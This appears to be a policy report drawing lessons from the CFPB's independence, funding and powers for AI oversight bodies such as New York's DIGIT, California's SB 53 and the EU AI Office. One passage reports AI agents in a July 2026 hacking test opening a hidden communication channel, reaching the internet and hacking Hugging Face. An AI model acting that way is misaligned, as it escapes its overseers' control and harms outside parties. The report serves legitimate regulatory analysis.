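# What the design of consumer financial protection regulators can teach AI oversight bodies

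## What is a consumer financial protection regulator, and why was the American one built to be independent?

A consumer financial protection regulator is a public body that polices how banks, lenders and other financial firms treat the people who use their products. The American one is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (the CFPB, or simply the bureau), which Congress created in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Its history is relevant to AI oversight because Congress designed it to withstand pressure from the industry it regulated, and its opponents have since dismantled much of what Congress built.

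For a mortgage, for example, the regulator's rules determine what a lender must disclose before the borrower signs, and whether the lender must first check that the borrower can afford the payments. Later, the regulator's examiners can inspect the files of the company that collects the payments. A borrower who finds a fee she never agreed to can complain to the regulator, which forwards the complaint to the company for a reply. If the company has broken the law, the regulator can sue it. *The CFPB* (Brown and Silberman, 2026) argues that disclosure alone cannot replace these powers (Silberman is a former acting deputy director of the bureau). People rarely buy a home, the price of a mortgage has many parts, and some of the cost depends on later events that are hard to predict, so a firm can profit from its customers' mistakes even when it has told them everything.

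Consumer protection is a different job from solvency supervision, which specialists call prudential supervision. Solvency supervisors check whether a bank can absorb its losses and repay its depositors. A practice that is good for the bank's balance sheet may be bad for the customer, at least for a while. In *Unsafe at Any Rate* (2007), Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, described a broker who steers a family that qualifies for a 6.5 per cent mortgage into one at 9.5 per cent because the lender pays him a fee for doing so. On a 30-year loan of $200,000, the family pays about $420 more a month, but an official who watches only the bank's health sees a profitable loan.

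### From Warren's article to the Dodd-Frank Act

In her article, Warren pointed out that American shops could not sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but lenders could sell a mortgage with the same chance of losing the family its home. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency founded in 1972, regulated toasters, and she proposed an equivalent agency for credit.

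Warren complained that the existing regulators' main mission was the stability of banks, so they paid close attention to bank profits and much less to borrowers. She also complained that their powers depended on what kind of company had made a loan, not on the loan itself. By her figures, regulated banks and savings institutions issued 23 per cent of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in 2005. Bank holding companies, under a different federal regime, issued another 25 per cent, and companies with no federal supervisor issued the remaining 52 per cent. The regulators knew that if a lender found them too strict, it could reincorporate under another regulator.

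Congress largely accepted this diagnosis after the crash. The new agency took over the consumer protection powers of seven federal agencies, according to *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest* (Wilmarth, 2012), a banking law scholar's defence of the bureau. In its report, the Senate committee blamed the bank regulators for putting lenders' short-term profits ahead of consumers, and held that this had helped to bring down the financial system. Even the law professor Todd Zywicki, a severe critic of the bureau, agreed that the old arrangement needed reform. In *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2013), he compared writing a joint rule to a meeting of the United Nations. But he saw no evidence that weak consumer protection had been a major cause of the crisis, and thought Congress could have given the job to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection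 agency, which at that time had no authority over banks.

The agency's independent design took shape during the bargaining over the legislation. The Obama administration's 2009 plan proposed a commission with several members, funded partly by yearly appropriations from Congress. The first House bill kept the commission and added an independent source of revenue. Republicans objected strongly to a free-standing agency, and by the time the bill reached the Senate in April 2010, its sponsors had turned the agency into a bureau inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank, under a single director. At least by Zywicki's account, the single director that critics later attacked for years was part of an attempt to meet their objections.

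The attempt won over few of them. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that created the bureau, passed the House by 237 votes to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39, and only three Republicans in each chamber voted for it. Within a year, Wilmarth reports, 44 Republican senators had said they would block any director until Congress replaced the post with a commission, took control of the bureau's budget and made it easier for other regulators to veto its rules.

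### Why insulate a regulator?

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it regulates. The usual explanation is that firms have more reason to lobby than their customers do, so capture can happen without bribery. Suppose a bank charges 20 million customers an unjustified $10 a year. The fee is worth $200 million to the bank, which will pay lobbyists to defend it, but each customer loses too little to write a letter about it. Elected politicians then hear mostly from the bank. Warren described consumer credit this way, saying that the industry had given $133 million to national political campaigns over five years and that no consumer lobby could match it.

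If politicians hear mostly from one side, an agency that depends on them will face the same pressure. Legislators can threaten its budget for next year, and a president with the power to dismiss its leaders can remove one who annoys a donor. Legal scholars had tended to equate independence with protection from dismissal. Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) argued that this was too narrow where political pressure is lopsided, and identified five other design features that help offset the imbalance.

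There was some evidence that industry could weaken a regulator through its budget. After Dodd-Frank passed, according to Wilmarth, financial firms used the appropriations process to cut the budgets of the two agencies that regulate securities and derivatives, just as both had new rules to write under the Act. He also points to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency that had inspired Warren, which had five commissioners and depended on appropriations. It issued one safety standard in its first five years and only seven in its first ten. In 1987 Congress's auditors blamed turnover and squabbling among the commissioners and recommended a single administrator. Warren had a higher opinion of the commission, citing its estimate that three of its standards saved more than $2 billion a year. Since the commission had both a board and an insecure budget, it is impossible to tell from its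 record which of them held it back, or whether one would have been enough to do so.

The banks' own behaviour also suggests that they expected insulation to work. In 2008 large lenders and their allies in Congress backed a new regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies that competed with the banks. That agency had a single director and funding from outside the appropriations process. Its supporters wanted the secure funding so that the two companies could not capture it. Wilmarth takes this as proof that the industry objected to the bureau's mission and not its structure.

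### The case against insulation

Opponents of the bureau's independence draw on a theory older than the bureau. The New Deal of the 1930s created expert agencies insulated from politics, and by the 1970s many scholars had concluded that this insulation made them worse. Zywicki argues that political oversight gives an agency information, because legislators hear from the people who bear the cost of a rule. An agency that can ignore legislators loses that information. He expected the bureau to focus too narrowly, act too cautiously and try to expand its authority, making credit more expensive and harder to get.

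Solveig Singleton, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The CFPB Is a Failed Experiment In One-Sided Anti-Business Policy* (RealClearMarkets, 2025) that an agency with a single subject is easier to influence than one like the FTC, which hears from many industries with different interests. She wrote that the bureau may have escaped the banks only to fall under the influence of trial lawyers and activists, neither of whom pays for excessive regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Myth of Independence at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* treats capture by consumer and progressive groups as fact. Singleton presents capture only as a possibility, and she names no rule that trial lawyers or activists dictated. Her argument about structure is still reasonable, and nothing in the bureau's design answered it, because every safeguard was meant to stop pressure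 from Congress and the White House. The Cato Institute (2025) adds that interest groups can influence an agency's staff directly, without going through a legislator.

Another concern is democratic control, since a director who is hard to remove or defund is protected whether right or wrong. Jolina Cuaresma, a lawyer at the bureau from 2012 to 2015, argues, citing its leadership and lines of accountability, that the structure meant to keep politics out instead brought it in. This could happen because an official who is powerful and hard to remove gives politicians more reason to fight over the appointment, as the 44 senators did in 2011.

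Everyone in this dispute agrees that capture is a danger, but they disagree about which pressure on a financial regulator is stronger and whether an agency that has shut out its elected overseers will still discover its mistakes.

### The original design, and three ways to use power

Under the 2010 Act, a single director ran the bureau for a five-year term. The president could dismiss the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as for-cause protection, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2020. The Federal Reserve funded the bureau without a yearly vote in Congress, providing whatever amount the director judged reasonably necessary, up to a cap. The bureau could write rules, supervise firms, bring enforcement actions and handle consumers' complaints. Other financial regulators could overturn one of its rules only by a two-thirds vote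 of their joint council, and only if the rule endangered the banking system or the stability of the financial system. Zywicki stressed that the combination of these features made the bureau unusual. A year earlier, Wilmarth had argued that the structure resembled that of other federal financial regulators, because four of them were funded outside the appropriations process and two of those four also had a single head.

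Three of the bureau's powers are easy to confuse, and the differences between them matter a good deal for AI.

Rulemaking is the power to issue general rules that are legally binding on firms. For example, Dodd-Frank required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and the bureau's 2013 rule filled in the detail. Among other things, the rule gave lenders legal protection on many loans if the borrower's debt payments were no more than 43 per cent of income. A rule applies to every firm in its scope, including firms that have done nothing wrong, so firms know in advance what they have to do.

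Supervision is continuing oversight in which examiners ask a firm for records, look at its systems and tell it what to fix. They do not need to suspect wrongdoing to begin. Findings about a particular firm normally stay confidential, though the bureau has published anonymous summaries so that other firms can learn from them. Brown and Silberman note that the bureau chose which firms to examine based on the risk they posed to consumers, and that it supervised nonbank lenders as well as banks.

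In an enforcement action, the bureau accuses a firm of having broken the law. The case ends in dismissal or in an order, which may include a penalty and repayment to customers. From 2013 to 2024 the bureau filed about 30 such actions a year. One of the best known was against Wells Fargo, a bank that had opened accounts for customers without their permission. The bureau brought that case jointly with another federal regulator and the City of Los Angeles. Using one power can lead to using another, as when an examination turns up a violation that leads to an enforcement case, but a government can grant one power and withhold the others.

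### What the bureau returned to consumers, and what it cost

The bureau grew quickly. According to Melear's *Reining in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a critical paper for the free-market R Street Institute, its staff rose from 343 in 2011 to about 1,900, and its annual spending from $123 million to $923 million by the mid-2020s.

The bureau sets this against more than $21 billion in relief for consumers. Its *Fast Facts* (2024) attributes $19.6 billion of that to enforcement and $1.4 billion to supervision; the CFPB's web page (2024), updated a few weeks later, gives $19 billion and $1.7 billion. Penalties add more than $5 billion. Defenders treat the relief as a return on investment. Better Markets' *CFPB Fact Sheet* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, puts it at $1.5 billion a year, two to three times the bureau's funding. That ratio is about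 right over the whole period, but it falls to roughly 1.6 with the bureau's later spending.

"Returned" also overstates what the figure measures. It includes cancelled debts and reductions in what borrowers owe, and the 205 million people or accounts that go with it were "eligible" for relief. The bureau's enforcement totals count relief ordered, which is not always paid (*Enforcement by the numbers*, 2022). In 2015 a court found Corinthian Colleges, a chain of for-profit colleges, liable for more than $530 million over its student loans, but the company had already dissolved and could not pay (CFPB, 2015). On the other hand, the total leaves out changes firms made because the bureau existed, such as those to overdraft and similar fees, which the bureau valued at $6.1 billion a year.

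Critics object more to the costs the figure leaves out. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *Estimating the Cost of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to Consumers* (2026), put the bureau's cost to consumers between 2011 and 2024 at $237 billion to $369 billion, which would far exceed the relief. This estimate in effect quantifies Zywicki's prediction. The council found that interest rates were 0.16 percentage points higher on mortgages just above the 43 per cent line than on similar ones just below it. It attributed the gap to legal risk, applied it to the whole mortgage market, and then scaled it to car loans and credit cards by the number of complaints per dollar lent.

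The first step has some support, because an earlier academic study that the council cites found a gap of 0.10 to 0.15 points. The rest is much weaker. Credit Slips, a blog on credit and bankruptcy law, objected in *The Council of Economic Advisers Discredits Itself* (2026) that Congress created the duty to check that borrowers could repay, and that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy loans outside the protected category. If so, lenders lost their main buyers at the same point where they took on legal risk, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The council also applied the extra cost to loans below the line, which had served as its baseline, reasoning that the bureau scrutinized those loans to some extent too. Complaints measure how unhappy customers are, and a market can produce many of them because it has too little regulation. The bureau surely raised the price of some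 loans, but the council's total is not a credible measure of how much.

Someone designing an AI regulator can copy the bureau's funding without its director, or its examiners without its complaint database, so they do not need a verdict on the whole bureau. It is better to ask of each feature what problem it solved, whether it worked, and whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, present the same problem. A feature that works in finance can still fail for AI. For example, a regulator can order a lender to repay the amount it overcharged a borrower, but many of the harms that people fear from advanced AI do not involve a specific sum that could be repaid.

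## Who oversees frontier AI developers today, and with what powers?

In December 2026, no American agency has powers over AI developers equal to those the bureau had over lenders. New York and California have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The European Union has an office that can demand documents and impose fines. The American and British governments run institutes that test models with the developers' consent, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating two developers under its ordinary consumer protection powers. New York's system is the most like the bureau, because the state put its AI office inside a financial regulator and will make large developers pay for it.

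### New York's office inside a financial regulator

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewrite brought the law close to California's and lowered the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

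The final text, which the New York State Senate published as bill S. 8828, gives the work to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The department regulates the state's banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. Its acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, presented the office as an extension of the department's experience in balancing innovation with safeguards, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. But the law firm Alston & Bird points out that the department now has authority over large AI developers outside the financial industry.

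Hochul named the office DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. She also wants it to oversee the state's other AI and digital technology laws, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). The office is still very small. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul announced his appointment in September, less than four months before the law was due to start. Other department staff were already working on it, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) mentioned further hires in the following weeks and months.

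The Act has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It does not cover companies that only build products on another firm's model, or accredited New York universities doing research. Because the threshold is based on computing operations rather than on what the model can do, a developer that achieves the same abilities with less computing could stay below it.

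### What New York's developers must disclose

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

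A large developer must follow its framework, and within 30 days of making a material change it must publish the new version and justify the change. The state can punish a company for breaking its own safety promises, but the company decides what to promise. The bureau's mortgage rule set the threshold itself, at 43 per cent, whereas a developer in New York can choose its own thresholds. A vaguer framework will make a breach harder to prove.

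The Act also requires a large developer to send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts. This is narrower than the duty that news reports describe, which is to file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies consider asking for a less frequent schedule. The duty is still potentially valuable because it covers models that the public has never seen.

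All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

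It is doubtful that the Act, had it been in force, would have required OpenAI to report a break-in by its own agents in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. Without deaths, injuries or enormous damage, only the Act's clause on deception could plausibly cover a break-in like this one. OpenAI could argue that a hidden message channel is not a deceptive technique, or that the incident did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.

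Incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies, and Narayan proposes that it share them with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. From 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about incidents. The public can also report suspected incidents, but DIGIT has to review only the developers' reports.

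### Registration, rules and penalties in New York

The department opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). To register, a developer files a disclosure statement with its names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

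No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act sets no safety test for registering. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty, after a hearing, of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue. The attorney general may be able to seek more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reads the million-dollar penalties as also covering missing disclosure statements.

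Large developers also pay for the office, in proportional shares that cover the cost of administering the Act. The Act has no formula for calculating these shares, so a company cannot tell from the text whether its share will depend on revenue, computing power or something else.

DIGIT can write rules to implement the Act "as needed", but the law firm Davis Polk notes that it must first publish them for comment. The Act expressly allows DIGIT to consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as for information about what happened after an incident. A minimum safety standard would be harder to base on this wording, so DIGIT's rulemaking power is probably strongest for obtaining more information.

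The attorney general, Letitia James, handles most of the enforcement. She can sue a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

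On 17 November 2026 James announced a unit to do this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots and harmful intimate images, and provide technical expertise to other investigators. James is an elected official, so the unit does not answer to the governor, whereas DIGIT does. In September her office publicized a portal for whistleblowers at technology companies, although the RAISE Act, unlike California's law, does not protect them.

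The largest gap between DIGIT's powers and the bureau's is in inspection. The Act does not authorize DIGIT to send examiners into a company, question its staff or test its models, so it has to work from documents the developers write.

Hochul has announced a state research centre at Binghamton University that might partly make up for this. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says the centre will bring together more than 80 researchers to test frontier systems independently. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts its backing at $55 million. But the RAISE Act gives the centre no right of access to unreleased models, so it would need developers' cooperation to test them.

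### California's SB 53

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as New York's law and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports. Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

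SB 53 does not create a specialist AI regulator, require developers to register, or give the responsible agency broad power to write rules. It does protect employees who disclose serious dangers. This protection matters more when a regulator has no inspectors, because employees may be its only source of information apart from the company.

California may soon go further on inspection. StateScoop reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

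### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest powers. It is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. All providers of such models on the European market must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

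These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The office can now demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, which may include access to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. New York's DIGIT has no comparable power, though Hochul has said the state could look into a "kill switch".

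The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, hundreds of times the most New York can seek for a first violation.

The Commission can also update some parts of the Act, including the computing threshold, without a new law. Much of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The office is part of the Commission and relies on the EU budget, so it lacks the independence the bureau was meant to have.

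### Testing by consent in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its staff test models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release, and publish some of their findings. The center cannot compel a developer to submit a model, write binding rules or impose a penalty.

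Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 under a different name, is part of the government's technology department. It has tested leading models before release and does its own research into their dangers. The government set it up without statutory powers, so it relies on developers' agreement.

Voluntary testing lets specialists start work without waiting for legislation. But a tester that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it, and a company under commercial pressure can shorten the test or decline it. The bureau's examiners, by contrast, could insist on seeing a lender's files.

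### Release restrictions and subpoenas from Washington

In June 2026 the federal government improvised, and later lifted, restrictions on the release of new models. The episode showed that the government can intervene even without a regulator. Intervention is harder to predict without one, however, because developers have no settled procedure to follow.

Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that by late July the White House was close to completing a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Hess, it was still unclear how the review would work, how a frontier model would be defined, and whether the framework would be truly voluntary.

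The FTC has compulsory powers, but Congress did not design them for AI. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry began that summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

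The commission is relying on its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices. That authority suits a case in which a company overstated its safeguards to customers, but it is a poor fit for a dangerous model that the company has kept to itself and made no claims about. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, though it can seek an order and penalize the company for breaking it. Such an investigation starts from a suspicion, whereas supervision would let officials examine a developer's safeguards before anything had gone wrong.

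### Could Washington displace the state laws?

The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not yet agreed on rules to replace theirs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order that, according to Spangler, created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act about a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

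A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so StateScoop overstates the president's order on state AI laws when it describes it as banning states from enforcing them. Preempting a state law requires a valid federal law or regulation, or a court ruling that existing federal law already displaces it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a lawsuit, and notes that the White House later called for preempting state laws that regulate "AI development" in a policy framework.

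The most direct threat to state AI laws in Congress is the Great American AI Act, which would preempt them and authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. In June a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it. As of mid-November it was still a discussion draft and no one had formally introduced it. Even if it passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. There is also a plan for an industry-run AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US securities brokers.

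The White House argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down, and that the strictest states should not set national policy. The state laws for frontier developers differ less than this suggests, because New York copied most of its law from California's. New York's law also leaves room for a federal system by letting DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for incident reports. Davis Polk found no such standard when it reviewed the final Act.

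Dodd-Frank handled the same conflict differently, setting a federal minimum for consumer protection and letting states keep stricter laws. If Congress replaced the state AI laws with only voluntary testing, developers would no longer have any binding frontier safety duties under American law.

The table compares the main bodies as they stand in December 2026, with New York's powers as they will apply from January.

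| Body | Funding | Binding rules | Public reports | Inspection | Protected leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's DIGIT | Charges on large developers | Yes, to implement the Act | Yearly anonymized report from 2028 | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | State budget | No broad power | Yearly anonymized report from 2027 | None in SB 53 | None in SB 53 |
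| EU AI Office | EU budget | Some, through the Commission | No regular incident report required | Documents and model evaluations | None |
| US CAISI | Federal appropriations | No | Some test results | Only by agreement | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government budget | No | Some research and test results | Only by agreement | None |
| FTC | Appropriations and merger fees | Yes, by a slow procedure | Cases and orders | Subpoenas, but no routine examinations | For-cause clause, but the president dismissed two commissioners in 2025 |

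## Did money from outside the annual budget protect the bureau, and who should pay for AI oversight?

The bureau's funding protected it for about fourteen years from opponents in Congress who wanted to shrink it, until 2025, when Congress lowered the cap on that funding and the bureau's own acting director stopped requesting it. Both events are relevant to AI oversight because New York will charge large developers for its AI office, and some proposals for a national body would also raise money from industry instead of relying on Congress.

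### How the money reached the bureau

Under Dodd-Frank, the director determines how much the bureau reasonably needs for the coming year or quarter, taking into account any money left over. By custom, the director sends the figure in a letter to the Board of Governors, which runs the Federal Reserve. If the amount is within the cap, the Board must transfer it "from the combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System". Congress's appropriations committees do not review the figure. A director who needs more than the cap allows can ask Congress for an ordinary appropriation. The Act does not mention the letter, a gap that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) had to fill.

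The Federal Reserve has its own income, mostly interest on the government bonds it holds, plus fees for services to banks. In a normal year it sends what is left over to the Treasury. Funding the bureau slightly reduced that amount, so the public paid for the bureau indirectly, and no lender could pressure the bureau by withholding a payment.

The bureau's funding cap was originally 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of about $4.98 billion, or $597.6 million. The cap rises each year with an index of labour costs, so it does not depend on what the Reserve spends now. By 2024 it had reached $785.4 million, according to *The CFPB: The Beginning of the End?*, a critical paper from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. In July 2025 Congress cut the percentage to 6.5, which would lower the 2024 cap to about $425 million. That cut of $360 million, or 46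 per cent, leaves the bureau with less than half of the $923 million that Melear gives as its annual spending.

### The payday lenders' challenge

The most serious legal challenge came from the Community Financial Services Association of America (CFSA), a trade group for payday lenders. It sued over a 2017 payday loan rule, arguing that the rule was void because the bureau's funding was unconstitutional. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The CFSA argued that a standing right to draw money from the Federal Reserve was not an appropriation, and in 2022 a federal appeals court agreed.

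The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in *CFPB v. CFSA* in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a stated source of public money for stated purposes. Dodd-Frank names both, so it qualifies. He relied heavily on history. The English Parliament had often given the Crown money without fixing exact sums, and the first American Congresses let the customs service and the Post Office fund themselves from the fees they collected. He found nothing in the Constitution's text or in this history that required a yearly vote.

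Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. He objected to the combination of features. The bureau chose how much money to take, took it from a body that does not depend on Congress for funding, could keep what it did not spend, and could do this indefinitely. He argued that if this was constitutional, Congress could give the executive branch a permanent supply of money and lose its main means of control.

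A later Congress can repeal such an arrangement, but the president can veto the repeal. Alito's worry is therefore most serious when the president supports the agency and Congress does not.

### Congress lowers the cap

The Court's ruling allowed Congress to fund an agency this way but did not require it to continue. Republicans cut the cap to 6.5 per cent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. They passed it through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where the vote was 51 to 50. Senate Republicans had first tried to set the cap at zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the rules for budget bills did not allow it.

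Permanent funding meant that the bureau kept its money when Congress did nothing. Cutting that money required both chambers and the president to agree, or Congress to override a veto, whereas an agency that depends on yearly appropriations needs a new law each year to keep its funding. Republicans controlled the House for ten of the fourteen years from 2011 to 2024, and under yearly appropriations they could have demanded a smaller bureau in every budget negotiation. Even in 2017 and 2018, when they also held the Senate and the White House, they left the bureau's funding cap alone. Over the same period, the securities and derivatives regulators had to defend their budgets every year, and Wilmarth reports that the industry got those budgets cut soon after Dodd-Frank passed. This comparison is the best evidence that the bureau's funding did what Congress intended, although it is not a controlled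 experiment.

### Directors who asked for nothing

In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, whom President Trump had made acting director, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the quarter. He pointed out that the bureau had about $177 million in reserve, which was enough to cover it. He requested money again for the next quarter.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, also requested zero on 8 February 2025, the day after he became the bureau's acting director. He called its balance of $711.6 million "excessive in the current fiscal environment", Banking Dive reported. A single request for zero was easy to defend because the Act tells the director to take leftover money into account, and the bureau had plenty. The reserve, which would normally help an agency survive a bad year, gave a hostile director a respectable reason to stop the bureau's income.

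In October 2025 Vought said in an interview that he was working to "close down the agency" and expected to succeed within a few months. By November the bureau had spent most of the reserve, and he needed another reason not to request money from the Federal Reserve. He argued that the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings" to give. On 21 November he reported to the president and Congress that the bureau would need an appropriation, and government lawyers told a court they did not know whether Congress would approve one.

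### Does "combined earnings" mean profit?

The Federal Reserve had been losing money since late 2022. It had raised interest rates to fight inflation, which increased the interest it paid banks on their balances at the Fed until its expenses exceeded its income. A central bank can operate at a loss for years. The Fed stops its payments to the Treasury and keeps a running total of its losses, which it must recoup before the payments resume. In November 2025 the total was about $244 billion.

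On 7 November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the government, issued an opinion that Vought had requested. The office argued that "combined earnings" means profit, which it calculated by subtracting the Reserve's interest expenses from its revenues, and that without a profit the Reserve had nothing it could lawfully transfer. According to Fortune (2025), the theory had circulated among conservative lawyers since the losses began, but no court had tested it.

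The argument is better than Vought's motives might suggest. A company's "earnings" are usually its profit, and several dictionaries define the word that way. Dodd-Frank uses "revenues" elsewhere, so Congress may have meant something different by "earnings". The House version of the bill did not specify a source for the payments, but the Senate version, which became law, did. The argument also has a practical logic, since a central bank that is losing money has no surplus to share. Consumer Finance Monitor, the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog, adds that treating all revenue as earnings creates its own constitutional problem. It also argues that judges cannot rely on how the bureau and the Reserve have always read the phrase, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes. This last claim goes too far, because *Loper Bright*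 still allows a judge to treat a consistent reading dating from a law's enactment as evidence of its meaning.

Three federal trial judges have rejected the government's reading. The first, Amy Berman Jackson in Washington, had issued an injunction in March 2025 against dismantling the bureau. On 30 December she ruled that the injunction also required Vought to request enough money to run the bureau, and wrote that the government had "manufactured" the lapse in funding. In January Vought said he disagreed but requested $145 million for the quarter, Banking Dive reported. Four such requests would total $580 million, well over the new cap.

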